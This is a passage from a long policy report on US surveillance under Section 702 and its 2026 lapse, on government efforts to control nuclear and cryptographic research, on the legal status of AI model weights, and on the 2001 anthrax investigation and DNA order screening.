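Officials defend warrantless queries by pointing out that the agencies already hold the messages lawfully. The think tank CSIS's *Section 702* compares a query to an FBI agent using a suspect's tax returns in a tax-fraud case, which takes no warrant because the government already owns the forms. The FISA Court has ruled repeatedly that a query is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. But the tax comparison also partly supports the case for requiring a warrant, because for most crimes unrelated to tax, federal law makes investigators get a judge's order before they can see a tax return the government already has.

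Other federal judges have been less willing to accept the officials' view. The leading case concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011 as he tried to board a flight on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. Only after his sentencing did the government reveal that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) follows the case through the courts:

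- In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the government had lawfully collected his emails without a warrant, because it was targeting foreigners. It treated the later searching as a separate act that also had to be reasonable. The judges compared it to a mobile phone, which police may seize during an arrest but may not search without a warrant.
- In February 2025 the trial judge ruled that a US-person query normally requires a warrant. An exception can apply when getting one would hold up urgent intelligence work, but agents had searched for Hasbajrami's messages over many months, and she found no sign that a warrant would have got in their way.
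- She still allowed the evidence, because the agents had followed the rules of the time. An appeal was pending in March 2026.

If the appeals court agrees with her, trial courts in New York may exclude evidence from warrantless searches that the FISA Court allows the FBI to make.

The officials' practical argument is stronger than their legal one. ODNI says that agencies often run US-person queries as a first step, before they have probable cause. In the invented case, an odd order for valves would not give the FBI probable cause against Anna, but it would be a good reason to check whether she was in touch with a known weapons buyer. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has also argued that the government can't protect Americans in real time if it has to wait for a warrant.

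Reformers reply that judges can make exceptions for emergencies and that approval inside the FBI failed badly between 2020 and 2022. They also distrust any system in which an agent does not have to swear to anything. Locke Step's newsletter essay *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* raises an awkward counterexample. The FBI obtained court orders to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, with applications that contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Step answers that an inspector general could find the errors because the applications were in writing. This is a good point, although it supports requiring written records at least as much as it supports requiring a judge's approval.

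The burden on the courts would probably be modest. By the FBI's figures, no more than 38% of US-person queries return any Section 702 information. At the 2025 level, at most about 2,800 queries a year would give an agent anything to read.

How much a warrant requirement would hinder a weapons investigation depends on where the investigation starts. If the agencies already know the foreign buyer, as they did with Khan's network, they can read his messages and find the suppliers without any US-person query. A warrant requirement would matter more when the FBI starts with an American, as it did in two of the government's four weapons examples. In one of those, the American turned out to be innocent. A judge who insisted on probable cause might have refused that search, and the FBI would have had to interview the person without knowing whether they were part of the plot.

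### The compromises on offer

Several proposals fall between a full warrant rule and the present system:

- **A court order to read, but not to search.** Three Senate and House bills would require a warrant before the government could access an American's information. In 2023 PCLOB's majority also recommended that a judge approve access to the results, with a test closer to the FBI's own than to probable cause.
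- **A warrant with exceptions.** In April 2024 the House voted on an amendment that excused emergencies and searches to which the person had consented. It failed on a tie, 212 to 212.
- **Tighter internal checks.** A bill that the House passed in April 2026 would have FBI lawyers approve the searches instead of supervisors. ODNI would review every search monthly, and agents who knowingly broke the rules could face criminal penalties.

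The third proposal would have caught many of the past abuses, because agents ran searches that no careful lawyer would have approved. But the lawyers and ODNI work for the president, so it gives little protection against abuse that the president wants. PCLOB's version looks the most suitable for weapons cases. An agent with a reasonable hint about Anna could get approval without showing that she was probably guilty, and someone outside the executive branch would see the reasons.

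All of these protections would cover only Americans. The foreign trader, and any innocent foreigner whom the NSA mistook for him, would gain nothing.

### How the law lapsed

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and Congress postponed the date to 12 June while it argued. On 29 April the House voted by 235 to 191 to renew the law until April 2029, with the internal checks but no warrant. The same bill would have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, which has nothing to do with surveillance. On 5 June the Senate voted by 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

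By then the argument was partly about Bill Pulte, a housing regulator whom President Trump had named acting Director of National Intelligence. House Democrats said they would support no extension unless Trump withdrew the appointment. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted against it because it contained no warrant requirement, according to Locke Step. If they had voted for it, it would have passed by 217 to 199, so the warrant dispute contributed to the defeat as well as the Pulte appointment.

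The lapse had little immediate effect. Under the transition rules, court approvals and orders to companies stay in force until they expire, and the FISA Court had approved a year of surveillance in March. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were in no hurry to act. In November Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal because he feared companies might refuse to comply.

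That fear is reasonable but probably exaggerated. The Congressional Research Service explains that companies keep their protection from lawsuits and that the FISA Court can still compel them to obey. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, the court ruled that it could enforce orders issued before then.

### A secret ruling and a weakened oversight board

Congress is debating the search rules without a public version of the latest ruling on them. The FISA Court issued the ruling on 17 March 2026, and it reportedly deals with the filters analysts use to narrow their results. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff have said it concerns how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate's intelligence committee and support the programme, asked in April for it to be published within 15 days. The legal deadline for declassifying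 it passed on 13 September, and it was still secret in mid-November, according to Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*.

PCLOB would normally advise Congress on such a ruling. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member. The Board needs a quorum of three to open new investigations or issue reports in its own name, and coverage of the 2026 dispute gives no sign that it has regained a quorum. Its staff can still do some work, but Congress has had no follow-up to the 2023 report to test the government's newer claims, including those about weapons.

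### The defence bill and the March deadline

After the November elections, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress took office in January. Democrats had won control of both chambers, and many of them want a warrant rule. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, explained the hurry by saying that a law passed under a Democratic House and Senate would be "a very different 702".

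Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because there was no time to debate it separately. The attorney general, the CIA's director and Clayton asked Congress to act by 9 December, warning that delay would endanger the lives of troops abroad and people at home. That warning is hard to reconcile with Clayton's testimony, unless the officials meant the risk after March.

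On 12 November, 27 civil society groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of any bill that Congress has to pass, arguing that lawmakers should debate it properly. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) made a similar criticism. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee also opposed using the defence bill, and Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that any renewal could pass in 2026. The defence bill had other problems, including a dispute over total military spending, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and an account published on 4 December still described it as open. The House planned to sit until 17 December and the Senate until 18 December.

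The current approval is due to expire on 17 March 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the agencies will generally have to return to the 1978 procedure, which requires probable cause and an individual court order for each target whose messages they want from an American company. They could not write 350,000 such applications, so they would have to choose, and suspected weapons buyers would probably be near the top. But an analyst with only a hint about a new buyer would often be unable to show probable cause, and counterproliferation depends heavily on such early hints. Senators Cotton and Chuck Grassley suggested an alternative in June, when they asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Surveillance on that basis would depend on the president's authority alone, as Stellar Wind did in 2001.

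## Attempts to control private nuclear and cryptographic research

Besides conducting surveillance under Section 702 and the phone-records programme, the US government has tried to stop private people from publishing their own discoveries, mainly in nuclear technology and in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. It still controls nuclear knowledge but gave up most of its control over cryptography around 2000.

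### Secret from the moment of invention

The US government can normally classify information only if it owns, produced or controls it. The Atomic Energy Act is an exception. It creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data" on three subjects, according to the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982):

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
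- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Information in this category is classified from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, and stays classified until the government declassifies it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) calls such information "born classified". Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a citizen who sketches a bomb design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

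Disclosing restricted data is a crime under the Atomic Energy Act only if the person has reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The Act also directs officials to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas, and they have declassified most of what a civilian reactor engineer needs.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The author, a freelance writer named Howard Morland, said the information was already public. The department replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

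In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government sought a prior restraint, an order that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction. Judge Robert Warren believed it was the first of its kind in the country's history.

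Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and many skilled people. But the article contained ideas that he could not find in the public literature, and the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that they weren't there. Warren thought they could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb. He also saw no reason why voters needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

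The judge decided the case by comparing the two possible mistakes. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the error later. If he wrongly allowed publication, he wrote, it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Like Cheney's 1% doctrine, this reasoning gives much more weight to how bad the worst outcome would be than to how likely it is. He had found only that some country might get the bomb sooner, which is a much smaller harm than annihilation.

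The injunction lasted less than six months. In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper with a circulation of 11,398, printed a letter to a senator that contained hydrogen bomb details and a crude diagram, according to Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"*. The government considered the letter classified. One day later the Justice Department dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and a student newspaper in Berkeley, The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reports. The appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October, so no higher court decided whether the government may censor privately produced nuclear information.

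Five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Since then India (in 1998) and North Korea (in 2017) have claimed to have tested one, though many outside experts doubt India's claim. There is no public evidence that Morland's article helped either of them, though it might have saved somebody a few months without outsiders knowing. Libya is better evidence of how much a design helps on its own. It had one from Khan's network but was still far from a bomb because it could not yet enrich the uranium.

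### SILEX: a private enrichment process

An enrichment method is more dangerous to publish because enrichment is the step that Libya could not manage. In 1992 an Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing a process that uses lasers to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. An American enrichment company, USEC, bought the rights to develop it in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* classified parts of the process as restricted data, although private firms had produced them.

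Secrecy News reported that the owners did not object. They probably had little reason to, since an enrichment company needs government licences anyway and secrecy also keeps the process from its competitors.

Under a 1998 rule, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify private information as restricted data. The decision must be in writing and the public must be notified, so outsiders can at least count the cases. Public interest groups had criticised the whole idea of private restricted data. The earlier record is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) at first called SILEX the only case, then corrected itself after officials recalled another laser enrichment method and some laser fusion work from the early 1970s. In 1972 the government had also told anyone working on isotope separation to report a process once they had shown that it worked.

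How SILEX works is secret, but it is public knowledge that the process exists and that companies think it worth paying for. That alone could encourage another country to try to develop it. Arms control groups, including FAS, argued against commercial use for similar reasons. The owners are still pursuing it, and *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, a company document, describes a potential plant at Paducah, Kentucky.

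### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every kind of technology, but affects only people who apply for a patent. The Patent Office shows applications of possible military interest to the defence agencies. According to the Federal Register (2025), the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order if an agency head believes that publication would harm national security. The inventor then gets no patent and may not reveal the invention. An order lasts for a year, but the agency can keep renewing it.

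At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures that Aftergood compiled in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The most recent figure, 6,543 for fiscal 2025, comes from a weak source, a video transcript titled *Your patent sucks*. But it equals the official 2024 total plus the 102 new orders and minus the 30 cancelled ones reported in *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a web article dated 2024 that includes later figures.

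Most of these orders cover inventions developed with government support (FAS, 2016). The others, which officials call "John Doe" orders, apply to private inventors who received no government money. They made up 76 of the 674 new orders between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and another 18 reportedly followed in 2025.

The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that no court had ever reviewed whether a patent secrecy order was justified. Inventors can claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. Orders also outlasted the need for secrecy. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, partly because destroying the secret scrap would have cost about $650,000, but the secrecy order on the tiles' patent application stayed in force until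 February 1975.

The John Doe orders seem the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because they silence private citizens in advance, but as of 2013 nobody seemed to have challenged one under the First Amendment, according to FAS. An inventor who wants to avoid the risk of an order can publish without seeking a patent, and someone building a weapon is unlikely to apply for one, so the law mostly restricts people who have voluntarily shown their ideas to the government.

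### The NSA and the professors

For most of the twentieth century, governments did nearly all serious work on codes, and did it in secret. This changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if someone is listening to everything they send. A small example shows how it works:

1. The two people openly agree on two numbers, say 23 and 5.
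2. Each picks a secret number. One picks 6 and the other picks 15.
3. Each raises 5 to the power of their secret number, divides by 23 and sends the remainder. One sends 8 and the other sends 19.
4. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Both get 2, which is the key.

The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 but needs one of the secret numbers to find the key. Trial and error works with numbers this small, but if the first number has hundreds of digits, no known method on an ordinary computer is fast enough.

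*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the government reacted as this research spread. In 1977, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter shortly before its symposium on cryptography, warning that the talks might break arms export law. The writer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them.

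The following year the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he discussed it. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After newspapers reported the protests, the government lifted both orders within months, which suggests that neither secret was vital.

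Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, warned publicly in 1979 that unrestrained discussion of codes would seriously damage signals intelligence. In 1980 he wrote to the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic cryptography research, about two proposed projects. He said that publishing their likely results would harm national security, and suggested that the researchers, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, discuss funding with the NSA instead. The foundation funded both projects. It initially asked for up to 60 days to check sensitive results before publication, but MIT, where Rivest worked, negotiated different terms. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts.

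### Voluntary review

A study group of academics, with the NSA's general counsel as a member, then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system in which authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would suggest changes and explain them as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a five-person committee, and they could ignore the advice either way. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

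By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. The review was a light burden compared with a secrecy order. But Wallerstein doubted that the method would suit other fields, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. The NSA was not fully satisfied either. One "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and other people would already have read it because the NSA reviewed papers while journals were considering them.

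### Export rules and the Clipper chip

The stronger restriction was on exports. US law listed encryption as a munition, so a company needed an arms licence to sell it abroad. American firms often sold foreigners a weaker version with a 40-bit key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in about 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 56-bit key would take the same computer about 2,300 years.

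In 1994, under these rules, the State Department let a cryptography textbook leave the country freely but required a licence for a disk containing the same programs.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different approach, the Clipper chip. Telephone makers would build the chip, which used strong encryption designed by the NSA, into their phones. Each chip had its own key, and two government bodies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could get both halves and decrypt its calls.

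Civil liberties groups objected, and few customers wanted a phone that came with a government key. Foreign buyers had even less reason to trust it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could prevent government access. The chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected it, so a user could find a false block that passed the check after about 65,000 tries. The government abandoned the plan within a few years.

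### Bernstein and the end of most controls

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while a graduate student at Berkeley. The government told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued. His case concerned source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A computer usually translates this into object code, the instructions that it carries out.

In 1996 a district judge held that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed in 1999, by two votes to one. The full court then decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

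The US government moved most encryption off the munitions list in 1996. From January 2000, companies could export commercial encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. Some controls remained, such as those on sales to countries under sanctions. Daniel Bernstein's court challenge to the export rules ended in 2003 without a binding decision.

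The lawsuit probably contributed to the change, but commerce looks like the bigger cause. Foreign firms were selling strong encryption to anyone, so the rules cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from foreign governments. Millions of law-abiding people also needed encryption for internet shopping and banking.

### What the agencies lost

In the early 1980s the US government feared that published cryptographic research would give foreign governments codes that the NSA could not break, and alert them to weaknesses in their existing ones. It also worried that new ideas in journals might shorten the working life of its own code equipment, some of which dated from soon after the Second World War, and of the machines the NSA was designing to last until 2030.

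The fear about foreign communications was partly right. Snowden's leaked documents, published by newspapers in September 2013, described large amounts of encrypted internet data that the agencies had collected but had been unable to read. They also described how the NSA and GCHQ had recovered much of it by exploiting badly made software, getting help from companies and deliberately weakening some products. Encryption between a customer and an email company does not stop the company from handing over the messages under Section 702. The agencies lose more when only the users hold the keys. It is not publicly known how many weapons buyers the agencies have missed because of encryption.

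Little public evidence suggests that academic papers endangered American codes. Controls on publication would not have prevented one of the worst known breaches, in which John Walker, a naval warrant officer, sold code keys to the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1985. They also would not have stopped Khan, who took his centrifuge designs from an employer.

Secrecy also harmed security. Besides breaking foreign codes, the NSA has to protect American communications, and businesses need good encryption to resist fraud and spying. Landau (2015) recounts in *Under the Radar* that Google asked the NSA for help after intruders broke into Gmail accounts and stole the company's intellectual property. A company with weaker encryption would be more vulnerable to such intrusions.

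### Why nuclear control lasted longer

| | Nuclear technology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Needed besides knowledge | Enriched uranium or plutonium, and a large plant to make it | A computer |
| Who produces the knowledge | Weapons laboratories and a few licensed firms | A few dozen academics around 1980, later programmers in many countries |
| Lawful customers | Governments and power companies | Banks, businesses and almost everyone online |
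| Court rulings | An injunction for the government in 1979, never tested on appeal | Rulings for Bernstein in 1996 and 1999, the second cancelled |

Free-speech law explains less of the difference between the nuclear and cryptographic cases than one might expect. The government won in court against *The Progressive*, but the secret became public anyway. It loosened the encryption rules before any court had finally ruled against it.

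The main difference between controlling nuclear and cryptographic research is that nuclear weapons require physical materials. A country that has read about hydrogen bombs still needs fuel to build one, so nuclear secrecy can be of some use even after a leak. Anyone who has a published encryption method can write the program, so a single leak defeats the control.

Commercial demand was probably the next most important factor. Few companies lose money because SILEX is secret, and those most affected accepted the secrecy, whereas a large industry lobbied for looser rules on encryption. The number of producers also mattered, but it was partly a result of that demand, since the field grew once there were customers.

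### Free speech, software and AI models

American courts have let the government control some technical knowledge, though they give it less room to restrict ideas than working products. To block a publication in advance, the government generally has to show that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable. Judge Robert Warren thought a hydrogen bomb article met this test, but he also relied on a law that specifically covered nuclear data. The government would have no such law to suppress a paper on, for example, a new computing method, unless an existing secrecy rule covered the work.

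Programs are harder to classify because they both explain a procedure to people and make a machine carry it out. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges may consider what the code can do. The next year, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Published code therefore has some protection, but the government can regulate it more easily than an essay.

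Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They favour government power to restrict dangerous models, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They distinguish these algorithms from the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Nobody reads the weights one by one to learn an idea, and Mark and Scher compare them to object code. On this view, the government could require approval before a company releases the weights, but classifying the underlying research would face the much stricter test for prior restraints. The question matters in practice because the US government imposed export controls on AI models in 2026.

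The comparison is reasonable, but it relies on an unsettled point. Mark and Scher read the Ninth Circuit as having denied protection to object code, but the 1999 panel limited its decision to source code, and that decision no longer stands. They also acknowledge that a court may find it hard to separate what a language model does from what it expresses, because its purpose is to produce text. Researchers also study published weights to learn how models work, and share them for that reason. A judge might treat that kind of release more like Bernstein's than like the sale of a product.

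Even a clear ruling for the government would be useful mainly before release, because model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software. An order issued after publication would be too late, as the order against *The Progressive* would have been if issued after the *Press Connection* went on sale.

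## Biological laboratories and DNA suppliers after the 2001 anthrax letters

Nuclear secrecy is useful partly because a bomb needs material that few people can make. The nearest equivalent in biology is a sample of a dangerous microbe, or the DNA from which someone might build one. In the autumn of 2001, a person who already had such a sample mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory. It came to rely on laboratories, hobbyists and DNA suppliers to report suspicious people and orders.

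### Eighteen laboratories and a thousand suspects

The sender posted the letters to two senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida, in two batches postmarked 18 September and 9 October. Five people died, another 17 fell ill, and about 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

No agency detected the attack in advance. Some early victims had skin infections, which doctors mistook for spider bites. The first warning came in early October, when a Florida hospital happened to admit two employees of the same publisher and diagnosed inhaled anthrax. The sender had mailed the first letters more than two weeks earlier but had not yet mailed the second batch.

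Scientists identified the bacteria in the letters as the Ames strain, which has turned up in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. Investigators found 15 American and three foreign laboratories that held the strain. They used transfer records, subpoenaed inventories and entry logs to work out who had access to it. This required information about one small profession rather than the general public.

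Even so, investigators made preliminary checks on 1,040 people and investigated more than 400 of them in depth. If one person sent the letters, as the Justice Department believes, at least 1,039 of them were not involved. A search of the whole population would still have covered far more uninvolved people for each culprit.

The genetic tests took years to develop. In 2007 they led the FBI to a flask of spores at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher there, had created and maintained the batch. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a convincing reason.

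FBI agents then obtained authorisation to record whom Ivins phoned and emailed, put a tracking device on his car, searched his rubbish and questioned people who knew him. In July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment, he took a fatal overdose, so no court ever tested the evidence against him.

The letters were worded to look like the work of Islamist terrorists, and investigators interviewed witnesses on six continents. If the Justice Department is right that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, sent them, watching more of the public would not have stopped him. The most useful warning sign was probably in his laboratory's entry records, which nobody had reason to study before the first deaths.

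### The suspicion of Steven Hatfill

In the first four months, eight people named Steven Hatfill to the FBI. He had worked at the same Army institute from 1997 to 1999, and investigators had many reasons to suspect him. He had had access to the Ames strain, had boasted to colleagues that he knew how to weaponise anthrax, and had prepared slides about an anthrax letter attack. Two days before each mailing, he had also refilled a prescription for an antibiotic that treats anthrax.

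Most of this had an ordinary explanation. Hatfill had a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and people who train others to respond to biological attacks often write such scenarios. The signs therefore fitted a biodefence specialist almost as well as an attacker. The FBI finally ruled him out because he had never had access to the area that held the flask.

Investigating Hatfill was reasonable, but publicising the suspicion was much harder to defend. Attorney General John Ashcroft named him as a "person of interest" in August 2002, according to ABC News' *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million* (2008). That phrase has no fixed legal meaning, so Hatfill had no charge to answer and no trial at which to clear his name.

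He sued over the disclosure of details from the investigation. In June 2008 the government agreed to pay $2.825 million and buy him an annuity of $150,000 a year, without admitting liability, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs, on Department’s Settlement* (2008). The annuity runs for 20 years, which brings the total to about $5.8 million, the ABA Journal's *Scientist to Get $5.8M Settlement from DOJ in Anthrax Case* reports. A judge in the lawsuit held Toni Locy, a former *USA Today* reporter, in contempt in a dispute over her sources, and her appeal was still pending when the case settled, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Reporters Committee welcomes settlement in Hatfill suit* (2008).

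### What the genetic evidence could show

The Justice Department wrote that its scientists had "conclusively" identified the flask as the source of the spores. In 2011 a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the science at the FBI's request found that the genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's conclusion but did not rule out other sources (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). For example, the same mutations might have arisen separately in another batch, a possibility the FBI had not fully explored.

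The comparison samples were another weakness, because the FBI had asked laboratories for samples of their Ames anthrax and potential suspects therefore helped to supply the evidence. The department says that Ivins sent in questionable samples from his flask. *Anthrax* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI had not controlled the sampling rigorously and criticised the lack of any measure of uncertainty. A match means little unless scientists know how often an unrelated sample would also match, and searches of phone records have the same problem with false positives.

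Neither body gave an opinion on whether Ivins was guilty. Because the genetic evidence is not conclusive, the case against him depends more on his laboratory hours, his emails and envelopes sold near his home. This other evidence is substantial, but a defence lawyer would have challenged all of it.

The doubt also applies to the FBI's reason for clearing Hatfill, which depended on the flask. But nobody should need a genetic test to escape suspicion, and most of the other evidence against him had been discredited.

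### An artist's bacteria

Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, woke one morning in the spring of 2004 to find that his wife had died of heart failure. The paramedics he called noticed laboratory equipment in the house. Kurtz belonged to an art collective that made work about biotechnology and germ warfare, and he was growing bacteria for its projects.

Kosal (2004), in *Art or Bioterrorism?*, argued that the initial suspicion was justified, and several of Kurtz's supporters agreed. An unexpected death in a house with petri dishes was worth looking into. But the microbes were kinds that schools use for teaching, and the state health department said they posed no risk in or around the house.

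The investigation continued anyway. The search warrant cited the law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose, but prosecutors eventually charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud instead. He had tried to register with the company that sold the bacteria, but it rejected him because he lacked a proper laboratory. Robert Ferrell, a geneticist in Pittsburgh, then bought $256 worth and gave them to Kurtz, which Ferrell's contract with the company forbade.

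Prosecutors said they were protecting the public from the improper transfer of controlled bacteria. Kurtz faced up to 20 years in prison, according to Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008). In April 2008 a judge dismissed his indictment as "insufficient on its face", according to Thompson's *Exhibit showcases Buffalo artist's legal battle* (2008). By then Ferrell, who had cancer and had suffered several strokes, had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a $500 fine.

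The paramedics' false positive was almost unavoidable, and a competent check could have resolved it within days. The case then lasted four years because the government decided to look for another charge. Kosal feared that such cases would drive scientists away from sensitive research and stop colleagues from informally sharing samples. She did not measure this effect, but it seems likely, because biologists had shared samples for decades and prosecutors had rarely objected.

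### The FBI asks scientists for help

The FBI has few biologists for the number of laboratories and companies it would need to understand, so it has tried to get the people who first see orders and experiments to report concerns. Each of its 56 field offices has a weapons of mass destruction (WMD) coordinator, an agent who gets to know local universities, hospitals and firms. A laboratory manager who finds samples missing should know whom to call.

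Agents also brief suppliers on what to report, as part of the FBI's tripwire programme. Typical examples are customers who can't explain what a product is for or who want unusual delivery arrangements. Chemical suppliers receive similar briefings.

Amateurs were harder to reach because many had no employer or safety officer. From 2009 the FBI sent agents to iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. In 2012 it invited amateur biologists from several countries to a workshop in California. Many of them worked in community laboratories, where members share equipment and usually know what the others are doing.

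Supporters of this outreach say it builds trust in both directions. An agent who has visited a community laboratory is less likely to mistake a harmless hobby for a weapons project, the mistake the task force in Buffalo made. Members who have met the agent are more likely to call about something serious. Outreach also needs no new powers and no database. Regular contact with chemists might have helped the Japanese police make sense of the complaints about Aum Shinrikyo.

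Critics see it as a way to recruit informants. Because the FBI also makes arrests, a hobbyist cannot know whether a friendly conversation will end up in a file. Scientists also had reason to think calling the authorities was risky. In 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported samples missing. The FBI investigated, and a jury later convicted him, mostly of offences concerning shipments and research money.

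The anthrax inquiry shows how unreliable tips can be. The Justice Department describes 18 of the people whom investigators examined and ruled out, five of whom it calls foreign or foreign-born. An anonymous letter had accused one of these five of anti-American sentiments. Another of the 18 had been dead for more than a year when the anthrax letters went out. Informants tend to report people who seem odd or foreign, and a programme that encourages more reports will probably produce more reports of this kind.

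Both sides are partly right, depending largely on what the FBI asks for. An agent can check reports of missing samples and unexplained orders, but a neighbour's opinions are not evidence, and asking about them would turn outreach into the kind of monitoring that the Church Committee condemned. There is no public count of how many calls the programme has produced or how many mattered.

### How a supplier checks an order

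A biologist who needs a stretch of DNA usually orders it. The customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's four building blocks, and the supplier makes the molecule and posts it. This saves months of work on medicines and vaccines. It could also give someone part of a dangerous pathogen without a theft from a laboratory, so many suppliers screen their orders. The process has four parts:

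1. **The customer.** The supplier checks who is buying, where they work and whether they have a plausible use for the product.
2. **The order.** Software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which have links to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. **The follow-up.** If the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before they decide whether to fill the order.
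4. **The record and the report.** The supplier keeps a record of the order and tells the authorities if it cannot resolve its concern.

Follow-up on flagged orders is the main protection for innocent customers. Malicious orders are presumably very rare, so, as with phone records, even accurate software will flag mostly innocent people, such as researchers working on vaccines or diagnostic tests. A company that knows its customers can clear most of them with an email, while an FBI agent would start out knowing nothing about them.

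In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls the voluntary screening of DNA orders largely an honour system. He says that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, so a less careful competitor may win the business. He also warns that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable as AI helps people design sequences that resemble nothing in nature.

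### Screening without reading the order

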